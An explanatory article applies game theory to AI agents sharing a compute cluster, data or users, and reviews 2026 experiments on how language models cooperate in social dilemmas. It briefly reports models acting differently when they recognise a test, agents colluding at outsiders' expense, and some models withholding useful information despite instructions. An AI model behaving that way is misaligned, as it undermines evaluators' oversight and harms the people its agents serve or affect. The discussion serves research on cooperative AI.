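# Cooperation among AI systems that share compute, data or users: one-shot, repeated and institutional games

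## The Prisoner's Dilemma and what it assumes about AI systems

Game theory is the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. It applies to AI systems in any shared deployment, where several systems act for different people or organisations (their principals) and draw on the same computing budget, data or users. The Prisoner's Dilemma is the best-known model of how players can each make a sensible choice and all end up worse off.

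*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) simulates a case of this kind. Four researchers, Nadia, Viktor, Omar and Rosa, leave 92 jobs to run overnight on one cluster, and each has an AI agent to manage their jobs. The jobs need 288 million output tokens (the fragments of text that a language model writes and that providers bill for), but the shared budget is 100 million. If no agent cuts anything and every job runs at its planned speed, the budget runs out in a little over five hours. The ninety jobs that belong to Nadia, Viktor and Omar need about fifteen hours each, so none of them finishes.

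An agent can try to escape this by giving its own jobs more workers, so that they finish while there is still money. But the cluster also has a cap of 400,000 tokens a minute. When the agents together exceed it, the scheduler interrupts running jobs, throws away half-written output, generates it again and bills for it again. Speeding up can therefore pay for one agent and ruin the night if they all do it. (In the experiments separate agents did get less done than one agent serving everybody, for reasons that go well beyond grabbing.)

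### Payoffs, dominance and equilibrium

*Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) defines a game as a set of players, with a set of strategies and a payoff function for each. A player's payoff function assigns every combination of strategies a number representing how good that combination is for that player. In a one-shot game, the players choose once, so no one can reward or punish their choices in a later round.

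Suppose that only Nadia's and Omar's agents are on the cluster, with forty jobs each and a budget that pays for forty in all. Each agent has two actions. It can hold back, running half its jobs at the planned speed, or it can grab, running all of them with extra workers. The following numbers are invented for illustration. If both hold back, each finishes twenty jobs. If one grabs and the other holds back, the first finishes thirty and the second none, and the rest of the budget goes on rework. If both grab, rework eats half the budget and each finishes ten. Counting in tens of finished jobs, with Nadia's agent's payoff first:

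| | Omar's agent holds back | Omar's agent grabs |
|---|---|---|
| Nadia's agent holds back | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Nadia's agent grabs | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here, holding back is cooperation and grabbing is defection. The four payoffs have standard letters: T (temptation) for defecting alone, R (reward) for cooperating together, P (punishment) for defecting together and S (sucker) for cooperating alone. A symmetric two-player game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when T > R > P > S, and the payoffs in this game (3, 2, 1 and 0) satisfy that condition.

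If Omar's agent holds back, Nadia's agent gets 3 by grabbing and 2 by holding back. If Omar's agent grabs, Nadia's agent gets 1 by grabbing and 0 by holding back. Grabbing is better by one unit either way. In game theory, this means that grabbing strictly dominates holding back, because it yields more whatever the other agent does; in symbols, *u*(D, *a*) > *u*(C, *a*) for every action *a* open to the other agent. The table is symmetric, so the same holds for Omar's agent. Both agents therefore grab and get 1 each, although each would have got 2 if both had held back.

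The argument for defection requires each player to know only its own payoffs, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out. Nadia's agent doesn't need to predict what Omar's agent will do, or even assume that it is rational, and a better forecast would not change its own choice. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *CoopEval* that recent language models defect in one-shot games with the same four payoffs when told to maximise their own points.

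Mutual defection is also the game's Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only its own. If both agents grab, one that switches alone drops from 1 to 0. If both hold back, either gains by grabbing (2 becomes 3), and if only one grabs, the other gains by joining in (0 becomes 1). Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players may randomise, and his 1951 paper adds that no equilibrium can involve a dominated strategy. Holding back is dominated, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium even if the agents can choose at random between the two actions. Both agents could do better only by switching together, and nothing in the game lets them do that.

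Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher introduced the Prisoner's Dilemma in an experiment at the RAND Corporation in January 1950. The mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story for an audience of psychologists. In it, two suspects in separate cells can each confess or stay silent. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both confess than if they both stay silent. The name first appeared in print in 1957, in a book by Luce and Raiffa.

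### More than two players

Most shared deployments have more than two agents, and the usual extension of the dilemma to larger groups is the public goods game. A public good is a benefit that everyone enjoys, whether or not they contributed to it. An example is a dataset that many agents use and that any of them could spend some compute cleaning.

Each of N players holds 1 unit and either keeps it or puts it into a pot. The pot grows by a factor *r*, and all N players split it equally, including those who put nothing in. Write *c* = 1 for a player who contributes and *c* = 0 for one who does not, and let K be the number of contributors. A player's payoff is then

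1 − *c* + *r*K/N.

A player who contributes gives up 1 unit and gets back *r*/N of it through the pot. When *r* is below N, contributing loses the player 1 − *r*/N however many others contribute, so keeping the unit (free-riding) is dominant. But if K players contribute, the N payoffs add up to N + (*r* − 1)K, so every contribution raises the group's total as long as *r* is above 1. Each player ends up with *r* if everyone contributes and 1 if no one does. The dilemma therefore exists for any *r* between 1 and N.

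Tewolde and colleagues use three players and *r* = 1.5. If all contribute, each ends with 1.5. If one player keeps its unit, it ends with 2 and the other two end with 1 each. If only one player contributes, it ends with 0.5 and the other two end with 1.5 each. If nobody contributes, each ends with 1.

The two-agent table above belongs to the same family. With N = 2 and *r* = 4/3, the payoffs are 5/3, 4/3, 1 and 2/3. Multiplying them by three and subtracting two gives 3, 2, 1 and 0, and does not change how the actions compare.

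Cooperation seems harder in larger groups. With *r* fixed at 1.5, a contributor gets back half its unit in a group of three and about a tenth of it in a group of sixteen. More players must also contribute before any contributor gains. When K players contribute, each of them ends with *r*K/N. This exceeds the 1 each would have had with no contributors only if K is greater than N/*r*. In a group of sixteen that takes eleven contributors, so a few cooperative agents among free-riders would lose by contributing.

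That conclusion depends on holding *r* fixed while N grows, which may be wrong for many of the goods in question. A clean dataset serves the sixteenth agent as well as it serves the third, so the total benefit grows with the group and *r*/N need not fall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar objection from Brennan and Brooks. They argue that in realistic cases the incentive to free-ride grows with the number of players who already contribute, because each further contribution adds less, and does not depend on the total number of players. The first agent to check a dataset may catch most of the errors and the tenth hardly any, so the tenth has a stronger incentive to free-ride.

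### What the result assumes

The case for defection depends on five assumptions. Each can fail in a shared deployment, and the following sections cover them in turn.

- **The payoffs fall in the order T > R > P > S.** This is a claim about what the principals want and how the resource behaves, and it can be false of some players and true of others. In the overnight case Rosa tells her agent that Friday would be fine for her jobs and that it can bump them if the night is tight. Her agent gives up almost nothing by holding back, so it has little temptation to resist. If R is higher than T, the game is no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma, and an agent that expects the other to cooperate does best to cooperate too.

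- **The players are separate, and each cares only for its own payoff.** Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, worry about exactly this combination: competent agents, acting rationally for their principals, that produce poor results together. But the payoffs must include everything a player cares about, and an AI system could care about more than its own user. Suppose that each agent adds the other's payoff to its own with a weight *w*. Against a cooperator, cooperating is now worth 2 + 2*w* and defecting 3. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 3*w* and defecting 1 + *w*. Cooperation wins both comparisons once *w* is above one half. Tewolde and colleagues doubt that one can count on this, since it relies on users or developers choosing to deploy agents of that kind.

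- **The players choose independently.** Nash's theory assumes that each participant acts "without collaboration or communication with any of the others". The dominance argument uses the independence when it holds the other agent's choice fixed and compares the two actions. Two agents that run on the same model and reason alike from similar instructions might never reach the cells where one grabs and the other holds back. Software can also inspect software. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, observe that most game theorists had human decision-makers in mind, whereas an agent with access to another's source code can run it and see what it will do.

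- **There are no future rounds.** The game's first experiment already broke this assumption. Flood and Dresher had one fixed pair play a hundred times for pennies, in an uneven version of the game. Constant defection would have earned the two players nothing and 50 cents, and constant cooperation 50 cents and a dollar. Roth (1993), in *On the Early History of Experimental Economics*, gives the actual earnings as 40 and 65 cents. Flood and Dresher took this as evidence against the equilibrium prediction. Nash objected that the pair had really played one long game, in which each could react to what the other had done before, and that rotating the partners and hiding their choices until the end would have given a very different result. Researchers who share a cluster tonight will probably share it tomorrow as well.

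- **No agreement is enforceable.** Talk does not remove the dilemma by itself. If Nadia's agent promises to hold back and nothing binds it, the table is the same when the moment comes, and grabbing still pays more; Tewolde and colleagues make the point for non-binding communication in general. Nash set aside for separate treatment the games in which an umpire enforces what the players agree, and whoever runs a shared cluster could be such an umpire. Even a one-sided commitment can be enough, according to *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), if it is conditional. Once Nadia's agent has bound itself to cooperate if and only if Omar's does, Omar's agent is choosing between 2 and 1.

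Cooperation here means acting for the good of the group of players, which may help, harm or not affect people outside it. The suspects in Tucker's story cooperate by keeping evidence from a prosecutor, and Tewolde and colleagues warn that cooperation among AI agents can amount to collusion at others' expense. The Traveler's Dilemma, a game in their benchmark, is an example. Two sellers each set a price, and the one with the lower price takes the larger share of the market. The sellers cooperate if both charge the top price of $5, but undercutting drives rational sellers down to $2. Their customers would presumably prefer the lower price.

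## Which game a shared resource creates

The invented numbers for Nadia's and Omar's agents were chosen to produce a Prisoner's Dilemma. With a real cluster or dataset, the game depends on how much extra use benefits the agent that takes it and how much it harms everyone else. Fairly small changes in either can produce a different game, where the same remedy may have no effect.

### When overuse is a Prisoner's Dilemma

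Suppose *N* agents share a resource, and each can keep to its planned use or take one extra unit. An extra unit is worth *b* to the agent that takes it, but it also slows the resource, which lowers every agent's payoff by *c*, including the taker's. If *k* agents take an extra unit, each of them gets *b* − *kc* and each of the others gets −*kc*.

Whatever the others do, taking the extra unit changes an agent's own payoff by *b* − *c*, so a self-interested agent takes it if *b* > *c*. It changes the group's total by *b* − N*c*, so it does harm overall if *b* < N*c*. Overuse is individually rational and collectively harmful only if

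N*c* > *b* > *c*.

With four agents and *c* = 1, that means a *b* between 1 and 4:

| Value of extra use, *b* | Change for the taker | Change for the group | Each agent's payoff if all four take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −3.5 | −3.5 |
| 2 | +1 | −2 | −2 |
| 5 | +4 | +1 | +1 |

When *b* is 0.5, no agent takes the extra unit, so they need no rule. When *b* is 2, every agent takes it and ends up at −2, although they would all have stayed at 0 if none had taken it. When *b* is 5, every agent takes it and gains 1, so a ban would make them all worse off. The two-agent table for the cluster is the case *N* = 2, *b* = 3 and *c* = 2. Its payoffs are 1, 0, −1 and −2, and adding two to each gives 3, 2, 1 and 0.

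A cap on extra use solves the problem at *b* = 2 but blocks valuable work at *b* = 5, and the same agent may have either value of *b* depending on its principal's deadline. A charge of (N − 1)*c*, equal to the cost the taker puts on the others (here 3), avoids this. The taker then faces the full cost of 4 and takes the extra unit only when it is worth more than that. Whoever sets the charge has to know *c*, which may be hard to measure.

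As with public goods, the temptation to overuse a shared resource grows with the number of users if the total effect of each action stays the same. Suppose an extra unit does a total damage of 4, split equally among the users. Two agents overuse the resource only if *b* is above 2, but forty agents do so whenever *b* is above 0.1.

The derivation assumes that every extra unit does the same harm, which is not true of many resources. On the overnight cluster, extra speed interrupts nobody's jobs until the agents together exceed the cap on tokens per minute, and after that it causes substantial rework. The same issue arises with the best-known example of overuse, Garrett Hardin's 1968 story of herders who ruin a common pasture. Theorists have often treated the story as a Prisoner's Dilemma. In the version described in Elinor Ostrom's *Reflections on the Commons*, two herders cooperate by each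 grazing half the animals the meadow can feed. Cole and Grossman (2008) object in *Institutions Matter* that defection would not always be dominant if the story were modelled properly, and that the game would be closer to an assurance game (another name for the stag hunt, described below).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version that is still a dilemma, but in which the pasture can carry a few cows with almost no harm. The herders' total payoff is therefore highest when several of them still graze there. A rule that stopped every herder would be too strict, as would a rule that left a cluster idle all night.

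### Chicken, stag hunts and other neighbours

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, T is greater than R and P is greater than S, so an agent does better by defecting whether the other agent cooperates or defects. Reversing either inequality produces a different game.

Suppose that joint grabbing crashes the service and both agents lose the whole night's work. An agent that expects the other to grab now does better to hold back and finish a few jobs. This is chicken, after the contest in which two drivers head for each other and the one who swerves loses face. With T, R, S and P equal to 3, 2, 1 and 0:

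| | Omar's agent holds back | Omar's agent grabs |
|---|---|---|
| Nadia's agent holds back | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| Nadia's agent grabs | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

The game has two equilibria without randomising, and in each exactly one agent grabs. In a third equilibrium, each agent grabs with probability one half. Holding back and grabbing are then both worth 1.5 on average, and the service crashes one night in four.

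In chicken, the agents need a way to decide whose turn it is. A scheduler could toss a coin each night and signal one agent to go ahead and the other to wait. It would not need to punish anyone, because neither agent gains by ignoring its signal if the other complies. The waiting agent gets 1 by complying and 0 by grabbing, while the other gets 3 by going ahead and 2 by holding back. Over many nights, both average 2. Without such a device, the first agent to commit visibly to grabbing has the advantage, since the other then has to give way, but if both commit, the service crashes.

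A stag hunt arises when a job succeeds only if everyone contributes. The name comes from a story about two hunters who can catch a stag together, or a hare each alone. Say that the agents could pool compute to build a search index that both need, and that half an index is useless. With R, T, P and S equal to 3, 2, 1 and 0:

| | Omar's agent contributes | Omar's agent withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Nadia's agent contributes | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
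| Nadia's agent withholds | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both contributing is an equilibrium, and so is both withholding. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, which uses the same payoffs, notes that agents must coordinate to reach the first equilibrium but not the second. If *p* is the chance that the other agent contributes, contributing is worth 3*p* and withholding 1 + *p*, so an agent should contribute if *p* is above one half. There is also a third equilibrium, in which each agent contributes with probability one half. Cooperation in larger groups requires much more trust. Suppose ten agents must all contribute, and withholding is worth 2 when the other nine contribute and 1 otherwise. An agent should then contribute only if it thinks it more likely than not that all nine others will. If it treats their choices as independent, it must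 be about 93 per cent sure of each.

Each agent here lacks assurance that the other will contribute. A promise helps more than it does in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because an agent that believes the other's promise has no reason to break its own. But a promise is still weak evidence that an agent will contribute, since even an agent that plans to withhold wants the other to contribute and so has a reason to promise. A scheduler could give stronger assurance by collecting the contributions and returning them if any is missing, so that no agent risks ending up with 0. This game may be common. *Most Prisoner's Dilemmas are Stag Hunts* argues that repetition can turn a Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt.

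In a congestion game, an option is worth less the more agents choose it. Suppose there are two identical servers, and an agent finishes twenty jobs on a server of its own and ten on one that it shares:

| | Omar's agent uses server A | Omar's agent uses server B |
|---|---|---|
| Nadia's agent uses server A | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| Nadia's agent uses server B | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

The agents are in equilibrium when they use different servers, and also when each picks at random, though they then collide half the time. Neither gains from cheating, so punishment would be pointless. They need only a way to break the tie, such as a load balancer that assigns servers. Without one, similar agents may keep making the same choice. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) found language models no better at a game of this type than people or simple baselines. If one server is faster, but less than twice as fast,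 the agents still gain by splitting up. Each prefers the faster server, however, so they also need a way to take turns.

Finally, helping may cost nothing. Suppose that each agent holds a file that the other needs, and that sending it neither costs the sender anything nor brings it anything:

| | Omar's agent sends | Omar's agent does not send |
|---|---|---|
| Nadia's agent sends | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
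| Nadia's agent does not send | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

The agents' interests do not conflict, but all four cells are equilibria because neither agent can change its own payoff, so neither has a self-interested reason to send the file or keep it. If sending slightly lowered the sender's payoff, the game would become a Prisoner's Dilemma, and if it slightly raised that payoff, sending would be dominant. An instruction to help should be enough to make an indifferent agent send the file, but *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) found that some models withhold useful information even when told to maximise the group's success.

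### How models play the different games

Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GT-HarmBench*, tested fifteen models on 1,535 high-stakes scenarios, among them arms races and medical malpractice, each written to fit one of six games. They counted how often a model chose the action that maximises the players' total payoff. Some of the results, in per cent:

| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag hunt | No conflict |
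|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98 | 92 | 70 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 59 | 91 | 31 | 100 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18 | 91 | 85 | 100 |
| Average of all fifteen | 47 | 77 | 57 | 100 |

A model's record in one game is a poor guide to its record in another. Gemini 3 Flash usually defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma and cooperates in the stag hunt, as a self-interested player that trusts its partner would. GPT-5.2 cooperates more often in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where cooperating always lowers its own payoff, than in the stag hunt, where cooperating is the best reply to a cooperator. Distrust of the other player could explain its low rate of cooperation in the stag hunt, and if so, penalties for selfishness would be the wrong remedy. The models date from late 2025 or earlier, so the pattern matters more than the individual scores.

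Deciding which game describes a situation is difficult. Cobben and colleagues had GPT-5.1 sort the entries of a public catalogue of AI risks by the games that could describe them. The model classified 604 entries as involving strategic interaction between several parties, and matched each with three games on average. A verbal description of a shared resource is probably just as ambiguous until someone measures the payoffs.

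### The collective-risk experiment

Many joint projects need enough contributors but not all of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of 25 supporters of a proposal that needs 13 votes. If voting is a nuisance, a supporter gains by voting only if exactly 12 others do, because otherwise the extra vote doesn't change the result. Such a game has the stag hunt's problem of trust and chicken's problem of who should take on the burden.

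Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, used a threshold game to test whether models respond to incentives at all. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player privately puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a pool, and then everyone sees what each player contributed. If the pool reaches 120 units, the players keep what they have left. If it falls short, a catastrophe destroys everyone's savings with probability *p*. An equal split of the target is 20 units per player, or 2 per round.

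Whether paying makes sense depends on the risk *p*. Suppose each player is due to pay 20, which would bring the pool to exactly 120. A player that pays its share keeps 20 for certain. If it pays nothing, the pool misses the target and the player keeps its 40 with probability 1 − *p*. Paying is at least as good if 20 ≥ 40(1 − *p*), that is, if *p* is at least one half. Unequal splits do not lower this threshold, because no player will pay more than 40*p* to reach the target, and six payments of that size add up to 120 only if *p* is at least one half.

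The group's interest also changes at *p* = 1/2. Reaching the target leaves the six players with 120 units between them, while paying nothing leaves them with 240(1 − *p*) on average. Below one half, paying nothing is best for both the individual and the group, so there is no dilemma. Above one half, the game resembles a stag hunt. The players can settle on reaching the target exactly, but they can also settle on all paying nothing, because no player has enough to reach 120 alone.

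Huynh and colleagues ran 3,950 games with five commercial models of the kind a company might deploy in large numbers. In the basic version, six copies of one model played together, at eleven levels of risk from 0 to 1. The original instructions spoke of a "climate account" and a "disaster" and did not tell the player what its goal was. Another version used neutral wording and added that only the player's own cash payoff mattered. The average amounts paid per player, out of 40, were:

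| | Original, *p* = 0 | Original, *p* = 0.1 and 0.9 together | Goal stated, *p* = 0 | Goal stated, *p* = 0.1 | Goal stated, *p* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 19.9 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 35.1 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

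Under the original instructions, every model except Grok 4.20 contributed roughly an equal share at every positive risk, and contributions barely differed between risks below one half and risks above it. Human groups in an earlier experiment with the same rules reached the target in half their games at a risk of 0.9 and in none at 0.1.

Four of the five models paid about as much as usual even at zero risk, which is the most informative result. A player that strongly dislikes gambling might reasonably pay 20 to remove a ten per cent chance of losing everything, but at zero risk there is no chance of loss to remove. Concern for the others cannot explain the payments either, because they make the player poorer and help nobody. Stating the goal stopped most of these payments, but even then only GPT-5.6 Luna moved from paying little at low risk to paying a full share at high risk.

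Cooperative play does not show that a model has understood the incentives. At a risk of 0.9, an agent that works out the odds contributes 2 per round, and so does an agent that divides any target by the number of players and rounds. More games at the same risk would not distinguish them. On a shared cluster, an agent that always took an equal share of the budget would look cooperative on a busy night but would leave capacity idle on a quiet one.

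Groups with the same success rate can also differ in how much they waste. Groups of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and groups of Grok 4.20 both reached the target in every game, but Gemini players kept an expected 20 units on average and Grok players only 5, because Grok 4.20 went on contributing after the pool was full. Models that can identify the better option also don't always choose it. Huynh and colleagues asked the models in separate calls whether contributing or keeping was worth more. GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite usually answered correctly, and changed their answer when the level of risk made the other option better, but they hardly changed how much they contributed.

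The researchers then placed one model with five scripted partners. If the partners never contribute, the target is out of reach, and if they always contribute 4, they reach it without the model. In both cases the best reply is to contribute nothing throughout, but no model did so. An agent that doesn't know its partners follow a script might sensibly contribute at first to see how they react. That reason no longer applies once the outcome can't change, yet Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 still contributed between 8 and 16 units a game after that point. The display did not show the running total, so some of these contributions may have been due to arithmetic errors. The models played the best reply in 186 of a thousand games with scripted partners, and in all 186 it happened to be the equal share.

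Mixed groups failed in a way that tests of identical copies would miss. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite contributes exactly 2 every round, which leaves no margin. Qwen3-235B tends to contribute 2 for nine rounds and nothing in the last. Five copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite with one of Qwen3-235B reached the target in only 11 of 30 games, although Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite never missed it with its own copies. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 did better with the same partner because they tended to contribute slightly more than needed. Some excess contribution can therefore protect a project shared by agents from different developers.

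The player that contributes least to a group earns the most within it, whether or not the group succeeds. Huynh and colleagues simulated players that copied whichever models earned more. When the whole population was a single group of six, copying favoured Qwen3-235B, and at a risk of 0.9, groups reached the target 47 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent with models picked at random. In a population of thirty that mixed freely, copying favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at moderate and high risk. A company that ranks agents by earnings within one small team could therefore select the free-riders.

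### Whether simple games say anything about advanced agents

Some researchers doubt that more experiments of this kind are worth running. Cecilia Elena Tilli makes this case in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, also posted on the forum LessWrong in November 2025. Tilli accepts that the Prisoner's Dilemma helps explain how cooperation fails, but argues that toy experiments with current models are not robust evidence of how advanced agents will behave in real settings.

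Simple games are easy to score but leave out most of what matters in a real deployment, while complicated games make it hard to tell cooperativeness from general reasoning ability. Models also respond to wording that has nothing to do with the payoffs, and the classic games are probably in their training data. The collective-risk results give mixed support to these last two concerns. The original instructions called the game a collective-risk social dilemma, which a model could recognise from the literature. Removing the name and the moral language changed little for most models, but stating the player's goal cut Claude Haiku 4.5's payment at zero risk from about 20 units to almost none.

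Tilli also argues that current agents are not very strategic, so they may cooperate out of incompetence, which may falsely reassure observers. The payments at zero risk are a clear example. If an agent pays because it has not noticed that paying is pointless, a more capable successor might notice and stop.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Cobben and colleagues had another model read the reasoning of ten of their models, and found signs of this in 0.34 per cent of samples on average. That is somewhat reassuring, but the check can catch only what a model writes down.

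Tilli would rather measure properties of agents, such as whether they keep commitments even when doing so leaves them worse off, and study how each property affects what happens when agents interact. Simulated games would still be useful for testing the resulting predictions.

Defenders of controlled games reply that such games are good at isolating causes. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), which is about international relations, presents them as a way to probe mechanisms and generate hypotheses, not as a substitute for historical evidence. The collective-risk experiment, for example, exposed the models' habit by setting the risk to zero and holding everything else fixed, which nobody can do on a working cluster.

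There is also some evidence that results carry over from one setting to another. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) estimated from models' choices how much weight they gave to their own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment. They estimated mistakes and short-sighted planning at the same time, to avoid treating mistakes as preferences. Estimates from one social dilemma helped to predict choices in others, but estimates from standard questionnaire-style tasks, which measure one preference at a time, did not do so consistently. This is a problem for any plan to measure properties separately, and a later version of Tilli's proposal, *Agent Properties for Multi-Agent Safety*, includes properties that appear only when agents interact.

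In *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) had 41 open-weight models play six games, then had teams of each model analyse data and write scientific reports on a shared budget. Models that put more effort into a coordination game wrote more accurate reports, even after the researchers controlled for general ability. This is a correlation among fairly small models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. The teams also had a common goal, whereas agents on a shared cluster may work for principals who want different things.

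## Separate players or copies of one model

Nadia's agent and Omar's agent work for different people, but both may run on the same model. Whether that makes them one player or two depends on what counts as a player. The player could be the instance, which is a single running copy with its own conversation and memory. It could be the model, whose instances all share the same weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour). It could also be the user who gives the instructions, the operator who runs the service or the developer who trained the model.

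The game depends on who the players are. Suppose one operator controls both agents and wants as many jobs finished as possible, whoever owns them. The operator's payoff is the sum of the two numbers in each cell of the cluster table, which is 4 if both agents hold back, 3 if one grabs and 2 if both do. It does best by making both hold back, so it faces no dilemma. If the users are the players, the payoffs in the table still apply, because Nadia gains nothing from Omar's jobs even if the two agents are identical.

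Philosophers also disagree about where one AI system ends and another begins. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) describes work by Beckmann and Butlin that compares several views. On one view, each virtual instance is a separate individual. Others are based on the persona, the character a model takes on. The paper's own position is that two systems can realise the same self and still be separate candidates for having their own welfare. Two copies on a cluster could likewise share a character and still have separate payoffs.

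Agents that run on the same model might care about each other's results, which changes the payoffs, or they might tend to choose alike, which changes how likely each combination of choices is.

### Caring about the other agent's payoff

Holding back lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2, so it becomes the dominant strategy once each agent gives the other's payoff a weight *w* above one half. Below that threshold, the advantage of grabbing shrinks steadily as *w* rises, from 1 when *w* is zero to 0.5 when *w* is a quarter.

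The same reasoning works for the public goods game. A contributor loses 1 − *r*/N and gives *r*/N to each of the N − 1 others, so contributing is worthwhile if

*w* > (N − *r*) / (*r*(N − 1)).

With *r* = 1.5, the threshold is 0.5 in a group of three and 0.64 in a group of sixteen, and it stays below two thirds however large the group is. Moderate concern for others would therefore be enough even in a large group, provided that everyone has it.

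That proviso is the weak point. If Nadia's agent counts both users' jobs equally and Omar's counts only Omar's, Nadia's agent holds back, Omar's grabs, and Omar finishes thirty jobs while Nadia finishes none. The total is higher than the twenty they would finish if both grabbed, but Nadia has good reason to replace her agent. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* adds that, in an open system, an instruction to give up payoff may not survive stronger pressure to optimise.

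### Cooperating with a copy

Suppose now that each agent cares only about its own user's jobs, but that the two tend to choose alike. Let *p* be the chance that Omar's agent makes the same choice as Nadia's, whichever choice that is. If Nadia's agent holds back, it can expect 2*p*. If it grabs, it gets 1 when Omar's agent also grabs and 3 when Omar's agent holds back, so it can expect *p* + 3(1 − *p*) = 3 − 2*p*. Holding back is better if 2*p* > 3 − 2*p*, or *p* > 3/4. At *p* = 0.9, holding back is worth 1.8 and grabbing 1.2.

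This calculation follows evidential decision theory, which evaluates an action by the outcomes one should expect given that one takes it. Causal decision theory counts only the outcomes the action causes. On this view, the dominance argument still applies because Nadia's agent cannot influence Omar's, and grabbing is better by 1 even if the two agents are exact copies.

Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that this dispute is the same as the one over Newcomb's Problem. In that problem, a person can take or leave a thousand dollars in plain view, and also receives a million if and only if a predictor expects them to leave the thousand. Lewis notes that one way to predict someone's choice is to put a replica of them in the same situation and watch what it does. The replica need not be perfect, and the most readily available one is another person facing the same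 choice, such as a fellow prisoner. If the same rule applies to both people, each gets the million if and only if the other leaves their thousand, which makes the game a Prisoner's Dilemma.

Lewis also worked out how reliable the replica must be for the two theories to disagree. If *r* is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million, the replica must match more than (1 + *r*)/2 of the time. If value is measured in dollars, the threshold is 0.5005, hardly better than chance. On the cluster, an agent gains 1 by grabbing and 2 from the other agent's restraint, so *r* is one half and the threshold is again three quarters.

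The argument for cooperating is that people who leave the thousand in Newcomb's problem will probably get their million, and prisoners who cooperate will probably have partners who do the same. Leslie (1991) defends a strong version of it with a universe whose two halves contain exact doubles. Someone who wants a bird killed in the other half need only throw a stone at the matching bird in this one, because an exact double would have to throw one too. Leslie calls this "quasi-causing" and accepts that it is not real causation, but thinks it just as good for making sure that things happen. Two model instances with the same weights and the same input, and no randomness in how they pick words, come close to being such doubles, though the example sounds fanciful for people. The instances are in effect choosing between 2 each if they cooperate and 1 each if they defect.

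Lewis thought it rational to defect however alike the prisoners are and however certain they are of deciding alike. He reasoned that one prisoner's choice does not affect the other's, so each does better by defecting than he would have done by cooperating. A causal decision theorist can accept that twins who both cooperate end up richer than twins who both defect, and still hold that each cooperator would have been even richer by defecting. The disagreement is over whether an agent may treat its copy's choice as fixed when comparing its own options. More evidence of similarity cannot settle this, because both sides already grant that the similarity may be perfect.

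If Nadia's agent is sure that Omar's will hold back whatever happens, its own choice gives it no new evidence about Omar's, and both theories recommend grabbing. Evidential reasoning supports cooperation only with a partner whose choice varies with one's own.

### Policies that respond to similarity

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) avoids the dispute by making the principals the players. Each principal gives its agent a policy before the game. The agents then observe a single number, a noisy measure of how much the two policies differ, and choose their actions. A simple policy is to cooperate only if the measured difference is at or below a set threshold.

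One of the paper's examples uses the cluster's payoffs. Suppose the measured difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise, drawn evenly between 0 and 1 for each agent. If Nadia and Omar both set a threshold of 1, the gap is zero, both agents always cooperate, and each user gets 2. If Omar lowers his threshold to 0.8, the gap becomes 0.2, so his agent cooperates only when the noise is below 0.6 and defects 40 per cent of the time. That earns him an extra 0.4. But the gap also makes Nadia's agent defect 20 per cent of the time, which reduces Omar's payoff by 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 and cancels his gain. If cooperation were worth 3 to the other player instead of 2, he would have lost overall.

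Mutual cooperation is therefore a Nash equilibrium between the principals. A causal decision theorist can accept it because Omar's choice of policy causally affects what Nadia's agent observes and does. Programs that condition on each other's full code can achieve something similar, but here the agents need to condition on only a single number.

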